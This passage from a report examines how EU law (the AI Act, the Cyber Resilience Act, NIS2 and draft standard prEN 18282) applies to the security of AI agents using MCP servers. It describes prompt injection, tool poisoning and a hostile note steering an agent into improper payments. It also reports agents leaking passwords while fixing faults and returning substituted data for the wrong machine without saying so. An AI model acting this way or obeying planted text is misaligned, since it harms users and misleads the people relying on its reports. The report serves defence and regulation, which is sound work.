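| Sending the requested summary to a recipient the user named | Run without asking, because the user has already decided |
| Sending data to an address found in an email or on a web page | Ask, and show where the address came from |
| Deleting records, changing a password or making a large payment | Ask each time, and show the exact target or amount |
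| Using a permission that the user has not granted | Ask, and explain what the permission adds |

Several calls can share one approval if they carry out the same decision. Someone who has approved moving a meeting should not have to approve each notice to the participants.

### Where MCP defences leave gaps

In April 2026, Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared 49 attacks on MCP systems with 13 available defences, including scanners, gateways and tools that monitor agents as they run. They judged whether each defence was in a position to detect, block or limit each attack, but did not test the defences.

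By their count, 11 of the 13 address tool poisoning. Only one, a gateway from Lasso Security, addresses the interception of network traffic or DNS rebinding. None addresses control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker redirects the agent's sequence of tool calls, or poisoned messages between agents. CaMeL and multi-CaMeL, which were not among the 13, target much the same two problems.

The study's percentages are unreliable. One table lists ToolHive as covering every attack on registries, while another lists it as covering none. A defence that covers an attack may also work poorly against it, as the scanner tests by Shaikh and Montaruli showed. The list is still useful for spotting overlaps and gaps. For example, a company that buys three scanners may have three defences against poisoned tool descriptions and none against a support ticket that manipulates its agent.

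### Harm that passes every check

Suppose an agent may pay any supplier on an approved list up to €5,000 per payment. A hostile note in a shared file leads it to pay a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived. The token is valid, the supplier is on the list and the amount is below the limit, so the payment passes every permission check. ROPE has the same weakness, because an attacker may still influence which of several accepted values the agent uses.

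An agent can leak data without an attacker, just by trying to finish its task. Errico and colleagues describe agents that reveal passwords while fixing a fault, or combine tools in a way that leaks personal data. Every call is well formed and follows the available policies, but no rule covers that combination of tools.

Wrong answers are even harder to block because they need no suspicious tool call, and ROPE's threat model excludes them. In industrial tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, some agents that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones instead. The coordinating agent had fixed its program in advance and sometimes continued without detecting the substitution.

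Catching such errors requires checking the result as well as the permissions. Payment checks could include a match against delivery records, a limit on the daily total and a delay during which someone can cancel. A person or a separate program can compare an answer with the original records and confirm that those records concern the right machine and dates.

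## Which laws apply to an agent and to its MCP servers

Whether EU law requires checking an agent's results as well as its permissions depends first on what the agent is meant to do. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems mainly by their intended purpose and has no category for agents or MCP servers. Amendments adopted in July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes showing which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine, and that code puts no duty on anyone who builds or runs an agent.

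Most MCP servers are not AI systems under the Act, because an AI system must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A calendar server that only looks up dates does not do this, so the law treats it as a component of the agent and, separately, as ordinary software. A server that contains its own model for scoring CVs could itself be an AI system, and its author could have the duties of a provider, the party that supplies a system under its own name.

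### The high-risk test

The Act's strict requirements, including the cybersecurity duty in Article 15, apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways under Article 6.

Article 6(1) concerns products that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The Omnibus narrowed this rule. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system used only for convenience, user assistance or automation unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

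Article 6(2) matters more for agents in offices. It covers the uses listed in Annex III under eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Only the listed uses count, so an AI system is not high-risk just because a personnel department uses it.

A provider can still claim an exception under Article 6(3) if the system does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
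- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

No exception applies to a system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work. The provider itself decides whether an exception applies, but it must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

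Adding a human approval step does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, treat human oversight as a requirement the AI Act places on high-risk systems. Under the draft, the degree of human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July, so the final wording may differ.

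### Three agents that use the same calendar server

Suppose three companies connect their agents to the same calendar server. The server's code and tool descriptions are identical in each case, but the agents' legal positions are not:

| Agent | What it books | High-risk? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Code reviews | No | Rating the programmers' performance |
| Customer service | Repair visits | No | Assessing a person's creditworthiness |
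| Recruitment | Interviews | No, if it only books them | Ranking or filtering the candidates |

Annex III does not list software development, so the Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems does not apply to coding agents. Yet an attacker can do serious damage by manipulating a coding agent with a planted bug report, as the tests on Sentry's error reports showed. The Act classifies systems by the risk their use poses to people's health, safety and rights, so the classification is a poor guide to how attractive an agent is to attackers.

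One duty already applies to the customer-service agent. Since 2 August 2026, its provider has had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system (European Commission, *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, 2026). If a bank extended the agent from explaining loans to scoring the people who apply for them, the agent would become high-risk. Scoring companies from their balance sheets would not make it high-risk, because the Annex III entry on credit scoring covers only natural persons.

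The European Commission's draft gives a recruitment example much like an agent with an MCP calendar server. The system connects to the company's calendar tools, proposes interview times, sends reminders and arranges a sign-language interpreter when a candidate needs one. The draft treats this as a narrow procedural task and exempts it. It also exempts software that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it, and a tool that checks a candidate's bar membership against the official register.

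A system that produces a list of the "top 5 candidates" is high-risk, even if recruiters may overrule it, because its ranking is a main input to their decision. An automated background check that assigns risk scores is also high-risk, and it could not qualify for an exception because it profiles people.

Under the draft, linked components are assessed as a whole when together they serve a high-risk purpose. A company therefore can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting an agent that ranks candidates and books interviews into a ranking module and a scheduling module. Functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision can keep their exemption.

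The draft is less clear about agents in general. One passage applies the whole-system rule to agentic systems whose linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. Another could be read to deny the exceptions to any component of an agentic system, whatever its purpose. On that reading, even the interview scheduler might lose its exemption once another agent called it. The narrower passage fits the Commission's examples better, but the final guidelines ought to settle the point.

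### General-purpose assistants

Many companies will use a general assistant rather than an agent sold for recruitment. Under the draft, a provider that presents its product as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses will be taken to intend those uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service does not help if the advertising shows the product screening job applicants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may set a demanding standard.

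MCP makes it harder for a provider to show that its product falls outside the high-risk rules. The draft gives particular weight to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, and an assistant that accepts any MCP server can be connected to an applicant database in minutes. The provider would have a stronger case if it limited which servers the product accepts, or at least described the excluded uses consistently in its manuals, contracts and sales material. The legal test is still the purpose that the provider sets out in those materials, so capability alone does not decide whether the rules apply.

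### When the rules start to apply

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The dates in the Official Journal are now:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for systems covered through the product laws in Annex I. The original date was 2 August 2027.

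Systems already on the market get more time. A high-risk system that someone lawfully placed on the market or put into service before the relevant date comes under the Act's high-risk rules only once its design changes significantly. The European Union regulation applies this to the type and model, so a provider that sold one copy of a recruitment agent in November 2027 could go on selling the same design afterwards. There is a separate limit for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. (The Commission's May draft still gives August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems. The regulation adopted in July replaced it.)

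This exemption is an awkward fit for agents, which change constantly. Neither the Omnibus nor the draft guidelines explain whether adding an MCP server or replacing the model is a significant change of design. A recital of the original Act treats a significant change of design as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. A security patch to the calendar server probably doesn't meet that definition, but giving a scheduling agent a new tool for rejecting candidates almost certainly does. Replacing the model is a less clear case, which gives the provider of an older agent a reason to delay an upgrade even when the newer model resists prompt injection much better.

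### Who answers for what

Four parties may stand behind a single recruitment agent:

| Party | In the example | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company that sells the agent under its own name | Must ensure that the whole system meets the high-risk requirements |
| Deployer | The employer that uses it | Must follow the instructions for use, assign human oversight and monitor how the system works |
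| Model developer | The company that supplies the language model | Has separate duties for general-purpose models, and must help the provider under a written agreement |
| Server author | The person or company that wrote the calendar server | Usually has no direct duties, but may need a written agreement |

One company can have several of these roles. An employer that builds its own recruitment agent and puts it into service under its own name is both the provider and the deployer. This is true even if the employer charges nothing for the agent, because the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* covers systems supplied "whether for payment or free of charge".

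The roles also determine who enforces the rules. If one company or corporate group develops both the model and the agent, the Commission's AI Office generally has exclusive power over the provider. Exceptions include products under Annex I and some systems supplied by banks or police forces. National authorities supervise a start-up that builds a recruitment agent on somebody else's model.

A deployer can unintentionally become a provider. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this happens: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

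MCP users are most likely to do the last of these by accident. Suppose an employer buys a general assistant that its maker has clearly limited to low-risk work. The personnel department connects it to the applicant database through an MCP server and tells it to rank the candidates. The connection alone might not change the assistant's purpose, since an agent could use the same server to find a phone number. But the connection and the instruction together give the assistant a new purpose, and the employer takes on the provider's duties.

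The assistant's maker then stops being the provider of that system. It normally has to cooperate with the employer by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. The Omnibus spelled out these duties. They do not apply if the maker clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. An employer that ignores such a restriction may have to give the authorities a full account of the system without having a right to the information needed to write it.

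The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, it will often be hard to say exactly when a new connection turns a deployer into a provider.

### Agreements with the suppliers of tools

The provider of a high-risk agent cannot describe the agent's security without knowing how the connected servers behave. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement between the provider and any third party whose AI system, model, tools, services, components or processes it uses or integrates. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This duty starts on the same dates as the other high-risk rules.

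"Tools" and "services" plainly seem to include a commercial MCP server, although the article never mentions the protocol. A useful agreement for a remote calendar server would require the operator to announce changes to tool descriptions before making them, report security flaws quickly, and provide a test account. Advance notice of changes would help against rug pulls. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, free of charge.

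The Omnibus also added breaches of Article 25(4) to the infringements that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The agent's provider is plainly covered, but it is uncertain whether a server's author could be fined. The new provision refers to the obligations of "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator does not include someone who only supplies a tool.

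A third party that makes a tool, service, process or component available to the public under a free and open-source licence needs no agreement, unless it offers a general-purpose AI model. Under *Recital 89*, such developers should be encouraged to document their work, but they are not obliged to. The exemption makes sense for a volunteer who publishes a calendar server and has never heard of the companies that use it. If every provider of a high-risk AI system could demand a contract, many volunteers would stop publishing.

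The exemption releases the author from these duties, but not the provider. A company that builds a community server into its recruitment agent must still show that the complete system meets the requirements, and it can't ask anyone else for the evidence. It has to read the code, test the server, pin the version and repair flaws itself if the maintainer has lost interest. This may be cheaper than negotiating a contract when the server is small, but it may be the main cost of using free software when the server is large and has dozens of dependencies.

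A company can publish the code of its MCP server under an open licence while running the hosted service commercially. The licence covers only the code. A provider that sends candidates' data to the hosted service relies on a supplier, so the safer reading is that it needs an agreement with that supplier.

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that AI supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. With MCP, for example, an agent can find a new server in a registry and connect to it in the middle of a task, which leaves no time for a written agreement. Even when the list of servers is fixed, the deployer may add one that the provider has never seen and has no agreement for. The practical solution is for the provider of a high-risk agent to state which servers it supports and make the host refuse the rest.

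### When the Cyber Resilience Act covers a server

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to software and hardware sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, whether or not AI is involved. A company that sells a local MCP server is therefore the manufacturer of a product under the Act, even if every agent that uses the server is low-risk. The Act is the main EU law for the path traversal and command injection flaws described earlier.

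Whether the law covers a particular server depends on how it reaches users:

| How the author supplies the server | Position under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|
| A company sells it, or supplies it as part of a paid product | Covered |
| A volunteer publishes it as open source and earns nothing from it | Not covered |
| A company writes it only for its own use | Not covered, because nobody places it on the market |
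| A company offers it purely as an online service | Generally not covered |
| A company runs it remotely because its own app cannot work without it | Covered as part of the app |

The fourth and fifth rows depend on the term "remote data processing". If a manufacturer sells a scheduling app that needs the manufacturer's own remote server to perform one of its functions, the server counts as part of the product. A remote MCP server that customers reach through someone else's application is normally a service, which other rules cover.

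Open-source software comes under the law when it is supplied as part of a commercial activity. Charging for the software brings a project under the law, and charging more for support than it costs to provide can do so too, but accepting donations without aiming to make a profit does not. "Open-source software stewards", organisations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use, have lighter duties. They need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but they do not face fines. The foundation that now hosts MCP could be a steward for the official SDKs.

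A manufacturer that includes a community server in a paid product must check it with due care and is responsible for the result. It must also report any flaw it finds to the server's maintainers. The law does not apply to volunteers, and the obligations fall on the company that earns money from the code, much as they do under Article 25(4).

### Duties on vulnerabilities and reporting

The duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe incidents affecting the product's security, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The manufacturer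 sends these reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Manufacturers must report a vulnerability only if attackers are actively exploiting it. Most of the flaws in the surveys of MCP servers would not qualify, because researchers found them in tests and nobody has shown that attackers used them. The nginx-ui flaw is the kind the rule is meant for, but attackers were exploiting it before the reporting duty began, and the duty applies only to manufacturers within the law's scope.

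The remaining duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep a list of the software components inside them, and give users a way to report problems. They must also fix flaws without delay for the whole support period, which is at least five years unless people can be expected to use the product for less time. A company that publishes a commercial connector and then stops maintaining it during that period will be breaking the law. Five years is a long commitment for an MCP server, since the protocol changed its basic design within two years.

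### How compliance can count towards Article 15

Some recruitment agents will come under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk system that meets the article's conditions is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Omnibus repeated this rule in the AI Act to avoid two assessments of the same security measures.

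The shortcut applies only if both the product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A declaration that covered passwords and updates but ignored attacks specific to AI would not be enough. The shortcut covers only cybersecurity, so Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply.

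The shortcut covers the high-risk system as a product, so a compliant calendar server does not make the agent compliant. The provider can still use the server's documentation as evidence that it has addressed conventional flaws. An agent that exists purely as an online service will usually fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so its provider can't use the shortcut and has to show compliance with Article 15 directly. This is a real limitation because companies supply many agents that way.

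### Organisations that run agents

NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, regulates organisations rather than products. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, which includes cloud providers. They must manage the risks to their networks and systems, including risks from suppliers. They must also report a significant incident within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 72 hours, and send a final report within a month after that. Each member state puts the directive into its own law, so details vary by country.

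NIS2 does not mention MCP, and its requirements do not depend on the AI Act's risk categories. A hospital that lets a coding agent reach its internal systems has to control that access even though the agent is not high-risk under the AI Act. NIS2 may well not cover an ordinary recruitment agency, but it does cover the cloud company that hosts the agency's agent.

### The voluntary route in the United States

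The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act. It relies heavily on voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), although customers and government agencies can require companies to follow it by contract.

NIST stepped up its work on AI agents in early 2026. In January its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers how attackers hijack agents and which defences work, naming indirect prompt injection among the threats. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security. The same month, a NIST cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they may do, and proposed to examine MCP among other standards. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to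 AI and plans separate versions for single agents and groups of agents.

NIST's work deals with agents much more directly than the EU laws do. It addresses agents that hold credentials and call tools, whatever their purpose, so it covers the coding agent as much as the recruitment agent. But adopting it is voluntary, and a request for comments or a concept paper does not give a company a finished test to pass. An EU provider can still use NIST's technical work when deciding how to secure an agent, but following it creates no legal presumption that the agent complies with the AI Act.

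## What Article 15 of the AI Act and its draft standard require

Article 15 of the AI Act sets the cybersecurity duty for high-risk AI systems. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, prEN 18282, on how to meet it. The standard will become a harmonised standard if the European Commission cites the finished text in the Official Journal, and providers who follow it will then be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Until then, providers have to work from the article itself, which doesn't mention agents or prompt injection.

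### Paragraphs 4 and 5

The official text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 then deals with robustness and paragraph 5 with cybersecurity:

| | Robustness (paragraph 4) | Cybersecurity (paragraph 5) |
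|---|---|---|
| What the system must withstand | Errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | Attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities |
| Level | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient", with solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks |
| Measures | Technical and organisational | Technical |

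The AI Act's cybersecurity duty is in Article 15(5), which is the paragraph cited in the draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Some papers cite the wrong paragraph. For example, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 15(4), which sets out a different duty.

Paragraph 5 also lists attacks that a provider's technical solutions must address "where appropriate", with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them. Most have no close counterpart in MCP:

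| Listed attack | Description in the Act | Closest MCP case |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data set | None, unless a developer later trains a model on the hostile text |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating pre-trained components used in training | None, because an MCP server is not used in training |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake | Tool poisoning and hostile text in returned data |
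| Confidentiality attacks | None | Possibly the theft of private data through an agent |
| Model flaws | None | Possibly a model's failure to separate instructions from data |

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" clearly covers a stranger who emails hostile text to a user's agent. It covers the operator of a malicious MCP server less clearly, because the user approved that server. The operator should still count as unauthorised if the user approved a currency converter and the operator uses it to redirect the user's email. An employee who manipulates the employer's agent is a harder case, because the employee may not be a third party.

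### How much security is appropriate

Article 15 sets no threshold for cybersecurity, so a provider whose agent obeys 1% of planted instructions can't tell from the text whether that is good enough. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but not its attack success rate. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that Article 13 partly fills this gap. Article 13 requires providers to tell deployers what level of cybersecurity to expect and which foreseeable conditions could affect it.

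Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, criticise the wording of Article 15 as unclear and interpret it through other articles. Article 8 ties the requirements to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 allows some risk to remain, provided it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the law does not require complete resistance to attacks, because nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to defences.

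This reading is sensible, but it gives providers a requirement that keeps changing, because a new model may resist attacks much better than one released a few months earlier. Someone will have to decide whether "the state of the art" means the best model available or a typical one, and how soon a provider must catch up.

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report on the proposed law by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, stresses that the duty applies to the whole system. A provider can therefore make up for a weak model with measures elsewhere, such as narrower tools or a gateway. But the report warns that this may not always be possible, and that some high-risk systems built on emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply. If that is right, a provider can't defend poor security just by showing that nobody knows how to do better.

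Nannini and colleagues go further and argue that an agent complies only if something outside the model limits its privileges, for example by leaving the delete function out of its tools. They also say the agent should never have more access than the person using it. The tests of trained models support this as engineering advice, but it is too definite as a statement of the law, because Article 15 prescribes no particular design. A provider might justify weaker limits for an agent that can do little harm, but would find it much harder to justify them for one that can reject job applicants.

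### Where robustness ends and cybersecurity begins

Nolte and colleagues find that the AI Act separates robustness, which concerns accidental causes, from cybersecurity, which concerns deliberate attacks. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers both under the term "cybersecurity". This mismatch matters because Article 42(2) of the AI Act lets a certificate issued under the 2019 law count towards the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them.

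Machine-learning researchers call resistance to deliberate manipulation "adversarial robustness", although the AI Act treats it mainly as cybersecurity. Gardhouse and colleagues follow the researchers' usage when they describe robustness in Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working while someone deliberately tries to subvert its safeguards.

For MCP, whether a failure falls under paragraph 4 or paragraph 5 of Article 15 can depend on who wrote a tool description and why. Suppose a description tells the model to send each query to a second tool first, and private data ends up in the wrong place as a result. The failure falls under paragraph 4 if an honest developer wrote the description carelessly, and under paragraph 5 if an attacker wrote it. The model reads the same text in both cases, so one test could reveal both problems.

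The Act's wording is stricter for accidents than for attacks, however. Nolte and colleagues explain this by the provider having more control over its own system than over outsiders. The two paragraphs also have separate draft standards, prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness and prEN 18282 for cybersecurity. A provider that tests for misleading tool descriptions would do well to record the results under both.

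Paragraph 5 also omits the organisational measures that paragraph 4 requires. This is a strange gap for MCP, because vetting servers and reviewing their updates are largely organisational tasks. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether providers must take such measures anyway. Deployers, however, must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. The draft standard covers both technical and organisational solutions, though its annex on organisational controls is among the recommendations.

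### Whether the duty covers prompt injection and tool poisoning

The main argument for coverage is that the opening sentence of paragraph 5 is not limited to any technique. Someone who plants instructions in a support ticket is trying to alter what an agent does by exploiting a weakness in it. The paragraph later lists attacks, but Nolte and colleagues read that list as non-exhaustive, so an attack missing from it can still fall under the general duty.

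Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the article is broad enough to cover many forms of manipulation, but they argue that the list suits agents badly because its entries describe tampering with data, a model or an input at a particular point. An attacker may instead lead an agent through a series of permitted actions that each look harmless, as in the GitHub demonstration.

Prompt injection falls within the words "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", because a model that treats a stranger's text as its user's wishes is mistaken about whose instructions to follow. One could object that the model makes no mistake, since it follows the injected instruction correctly, but it is still a mistake when measured against the system's intended purpose.

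A provider might also deny that its system has a vulnerability, as several software makers did when Shaikh and Montaruli reported tool poisoning to them. The Act does not define "vulnerability". Nolte and colleagues suggest borrowing the definition from the CVE system, where it means a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An agent that forwards private email on a stranger's instructions meets that definition. The companies that rejected the reports were also responding as makers of general frameworks, whereas the provider of a high-risk agent is responsible for the complete system, including any framework it chose.

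"Model flaws" could also provide coverage, but it is the vaguest item on the list. Nolte and colleagues found no established meaning for the term in machine learning. It might refer only to coding errors, though they favour a wider reading that includes any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. Under that reading, a model's failure to separate instructions from data would qualify.

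Providers should assume that Article 15 covers both indirect prompt injection and tool poisoning, because its general wording is a stronger argument than the poor fit of its list of attacks. The poor fit matters more for what providers must do about these attacks. The Act requires five kinds of measure against tampering with training data, where appropriate, but nothing comparable against a harmful sequence of permitted tool calls. Gardhouse and colleagues note that Article 9 helps a little, because it requires providers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

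The Act places lighter duties on deployers than on providers, though deployers often decide which servers an agent can reach. Gardhouse and colleagues find that deployers have no duty to anticipate new ways of hijacking the agent. If the provider's instructions don't mention MCP servers, a deployer could add a risky one without clearly breaching its duty to follow them, unless adding the server makes the deployer a provider.

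### What the draft standard contains

CEN-CENELEC sent prEN 18282 out for public comment in May 2026. The full draft is for sale, at prices from €149.80 in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's catalogue entry. A free sample contains the introduction, the scope, many definitions and the table of contents. For the clauses that hold the requirements, it shows only the headings, which follow this order:

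1. The provider determines the relevant circumstances, including the system's operational context and the assets that need protection (clause 6).
2. It identifies vulnerabilities specific to AI (clause 7).
3. It identifies threats that could exploit them (clause 8).
4. It works out which risks are relevant and which it can accept (clause 9). A risk combines the probability of an incident with the size of the loss.
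5. It selects and implements measures (clause 10).
6. It verifies and tests the system (clause 11).
7. It documents all of this, including what belongs in the instructions for use (clause 12).

The results are meant to feed into the risk management system that Article 9 already requires, so the draft does not create a second one.

Clause 10 uses the five verbs from Article 15, with separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the listed attacks. CEN-CENELEC define "detect" as identifying an attack or an attempted one, and "control" as limiting or containing the consequences over time. For example, an alert about a suspicious tool result would be detection, and a cap on an agent's spending would be control.

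The draft standard covers threats to generative models, including large language models, under a single heading, 10.6, with no subdivisions. This clause starts on page 35 and clause 11 starts on page 36, while the five groups of attacks before 10.6 take up about eleven pages. A short clause can refer back to longer ones, so length alone is weak evidence of thin coverage. But Nannini and colleagues report that two major surveys of attacks on agents arrived too late for the drafting work, and that the January 2026 working documents did not reflect them.

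The draft standard defines indirect prompt injection as embedding instructions in data that an AI system later processes as input, in order to influence its behaviour contrary to its intended use. Its examples of such data are documents, web content and retrieved information. Tool descriptions are not among these examples, but the system also processes them as input, so tool poisoning fits the definition.

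Three other definitions differ from what a reader of Article 15 might expect:

- **Data poisoning** includes tampering with data used during retrieval or while the model is running, although the Act mentions only training data. A hostile document in a company's knowledge base could therefore count as both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, and the more detailed clause on data poisoning might apply to it.
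- **An adversarial example** is an input with a "small perturbation", such as an image altered by artificial noise. The Act's phrase about inputs that cause mistakes is wider, and a paragraph of hidden instructions is hardly a small perturbation.
- **A confidentiality attack** compromises the confidentiality of the AI system. The examples are the extraction of training data, model parameters and system prompts. The theft of a user's emails through an agent is not among them, though the wording leaves room for it.

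The testing clause has headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model and red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers, but none for prompt injection. One subclause covers what testers should assume an attacker knows. For agents, it may prove among the most important in the document, because defences that stop fixed attacks often fail against attacks adapted to them.

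Under the draft's third principle, a provider can use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as it justifies them in the technical documentation. The fourth is that nobody can eliminate every risk and that the measures come with no guarantee. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because no known technique stops all prompt injection. But this flexibility is hard to reconcile with the Joint Research Centre's warning that some systems may be unable to comply at all. Whether a provider can use a weak substitute will depend largely on how strict the standard's "objective criteria" for judging a measure are.

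### AI-specific and conventional security

The draft covers only AI-specific cybersecurity. It leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards and established practice, and defines it as cybersecurity that is not specific to AI. That definition doesn't help a provider classify a particular flaw.

Nolte and colleagues offer a test. Imagine replacing the AI model with a program that follows fixed rules. If the vulnerability disappears, it is AI-specific. Applied to the five points where attackers can enter an MCP connection, the test gives mixed results:

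| Attack point | AI-specific part | Conventional part |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | Hidden instructions that the model obeys | Two tools with the same name, which could also confuse ordinary software |
| Returned data | Planted instructions | False records that would mislead any program |
| Permissions | Hostile text that gets an agent to misuse valid permissions | Stolen tokens, missing audience checks and overly broad scopes |
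| Server software | Hostile text that leads the model to pass on a dangerous argument | The path traversal or command injection flaw itself |
| Distribution | An update that adds hidden instructions to a tool description | Impersonation, stolen publisher accounts and malicious code |

Attacks through tool descriptions and returned data are mainly AI-specific, while those through server software and distribution are mainly conventional. The postmark-mcp attack was entirely conventional, because the server copied emails without manipulating the model. Attacks through permissions are the most evenly split between the two types.

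The test works less well when an attack needs both an AI-specific and a conventional weakness. In Anthropic's Git server, an attacker could use prompt injection to exploit a path-checking flaw. Replacing the model with fixed rules would block the prompt injection, but an attacker who found another route could still exploit the flaw. The test therefore classifies the prompt injection as AI-specific and the flaw as conventional, even though this attack depends on both.

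Narrow scopes and pinned versions are conventional security measures that also limit the damage from prompt injection and rug pulls. Nannini and colleagues expect the standard to cover privilege limits, but they infer this from what Article 15 requires and do not quote the draft.

This division limits the legal protection that the standard can offer. The first sentence of paragraph 5 covers all "system vulnerabilities", not only those specific to AI. A provider that fully followed prEN 18282 would still have to show by other means that its MCP servers were free of ordinary flaws and that its tokens were properly checked. For some products, the Cyber Resilience Act provides a way to show this, but its standards are only beginning to appear, with the first published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience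 Act*.

### The public enquiry and related standards

prEN 18282 was submitted to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, according to its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In Germany the comment period ended on 15 July. Neither CEN nor CENELEC appears to have published the result of the enquiry. The catalogue lists the standard as not harmonised and gives 12 January 2027 as its planned publication date. The draft carries a warning that it may change without notice and should not be referred to as a European Standard.

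The Commission had asked for the AI Act standards by 30 April 2025. To speed them up, CEN-CENELEC decided that six of the most delayed drafts could be published after a positive enquiry vote, without a second formal vote. Nannini and colleagues do not name the six, but they list exactly six main drafts that had not yet reached public enquiry, so prEN 18282 is probably one of them. The aim was to finish by the end of 2026, but the planned publication date is already later than that.

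The remaining steps for prEN 18282 could take about as long as they did for EN 18286, the AI Act's standard on quality management. The enquiry for EN 18286 ended in January 2026, and its formal vote closed on 11 June, according to CEN's entry for the standard in *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be cited around April 2027, less than eight months before the duty begins to apply to recruitment agents. A negative vote or major changes to the text would leave providers with less time.

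Outsiders can't easily follow this work because working drafts are confidential and the enquiry version is only partly free to read. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Commission had been asked to make the process more open.

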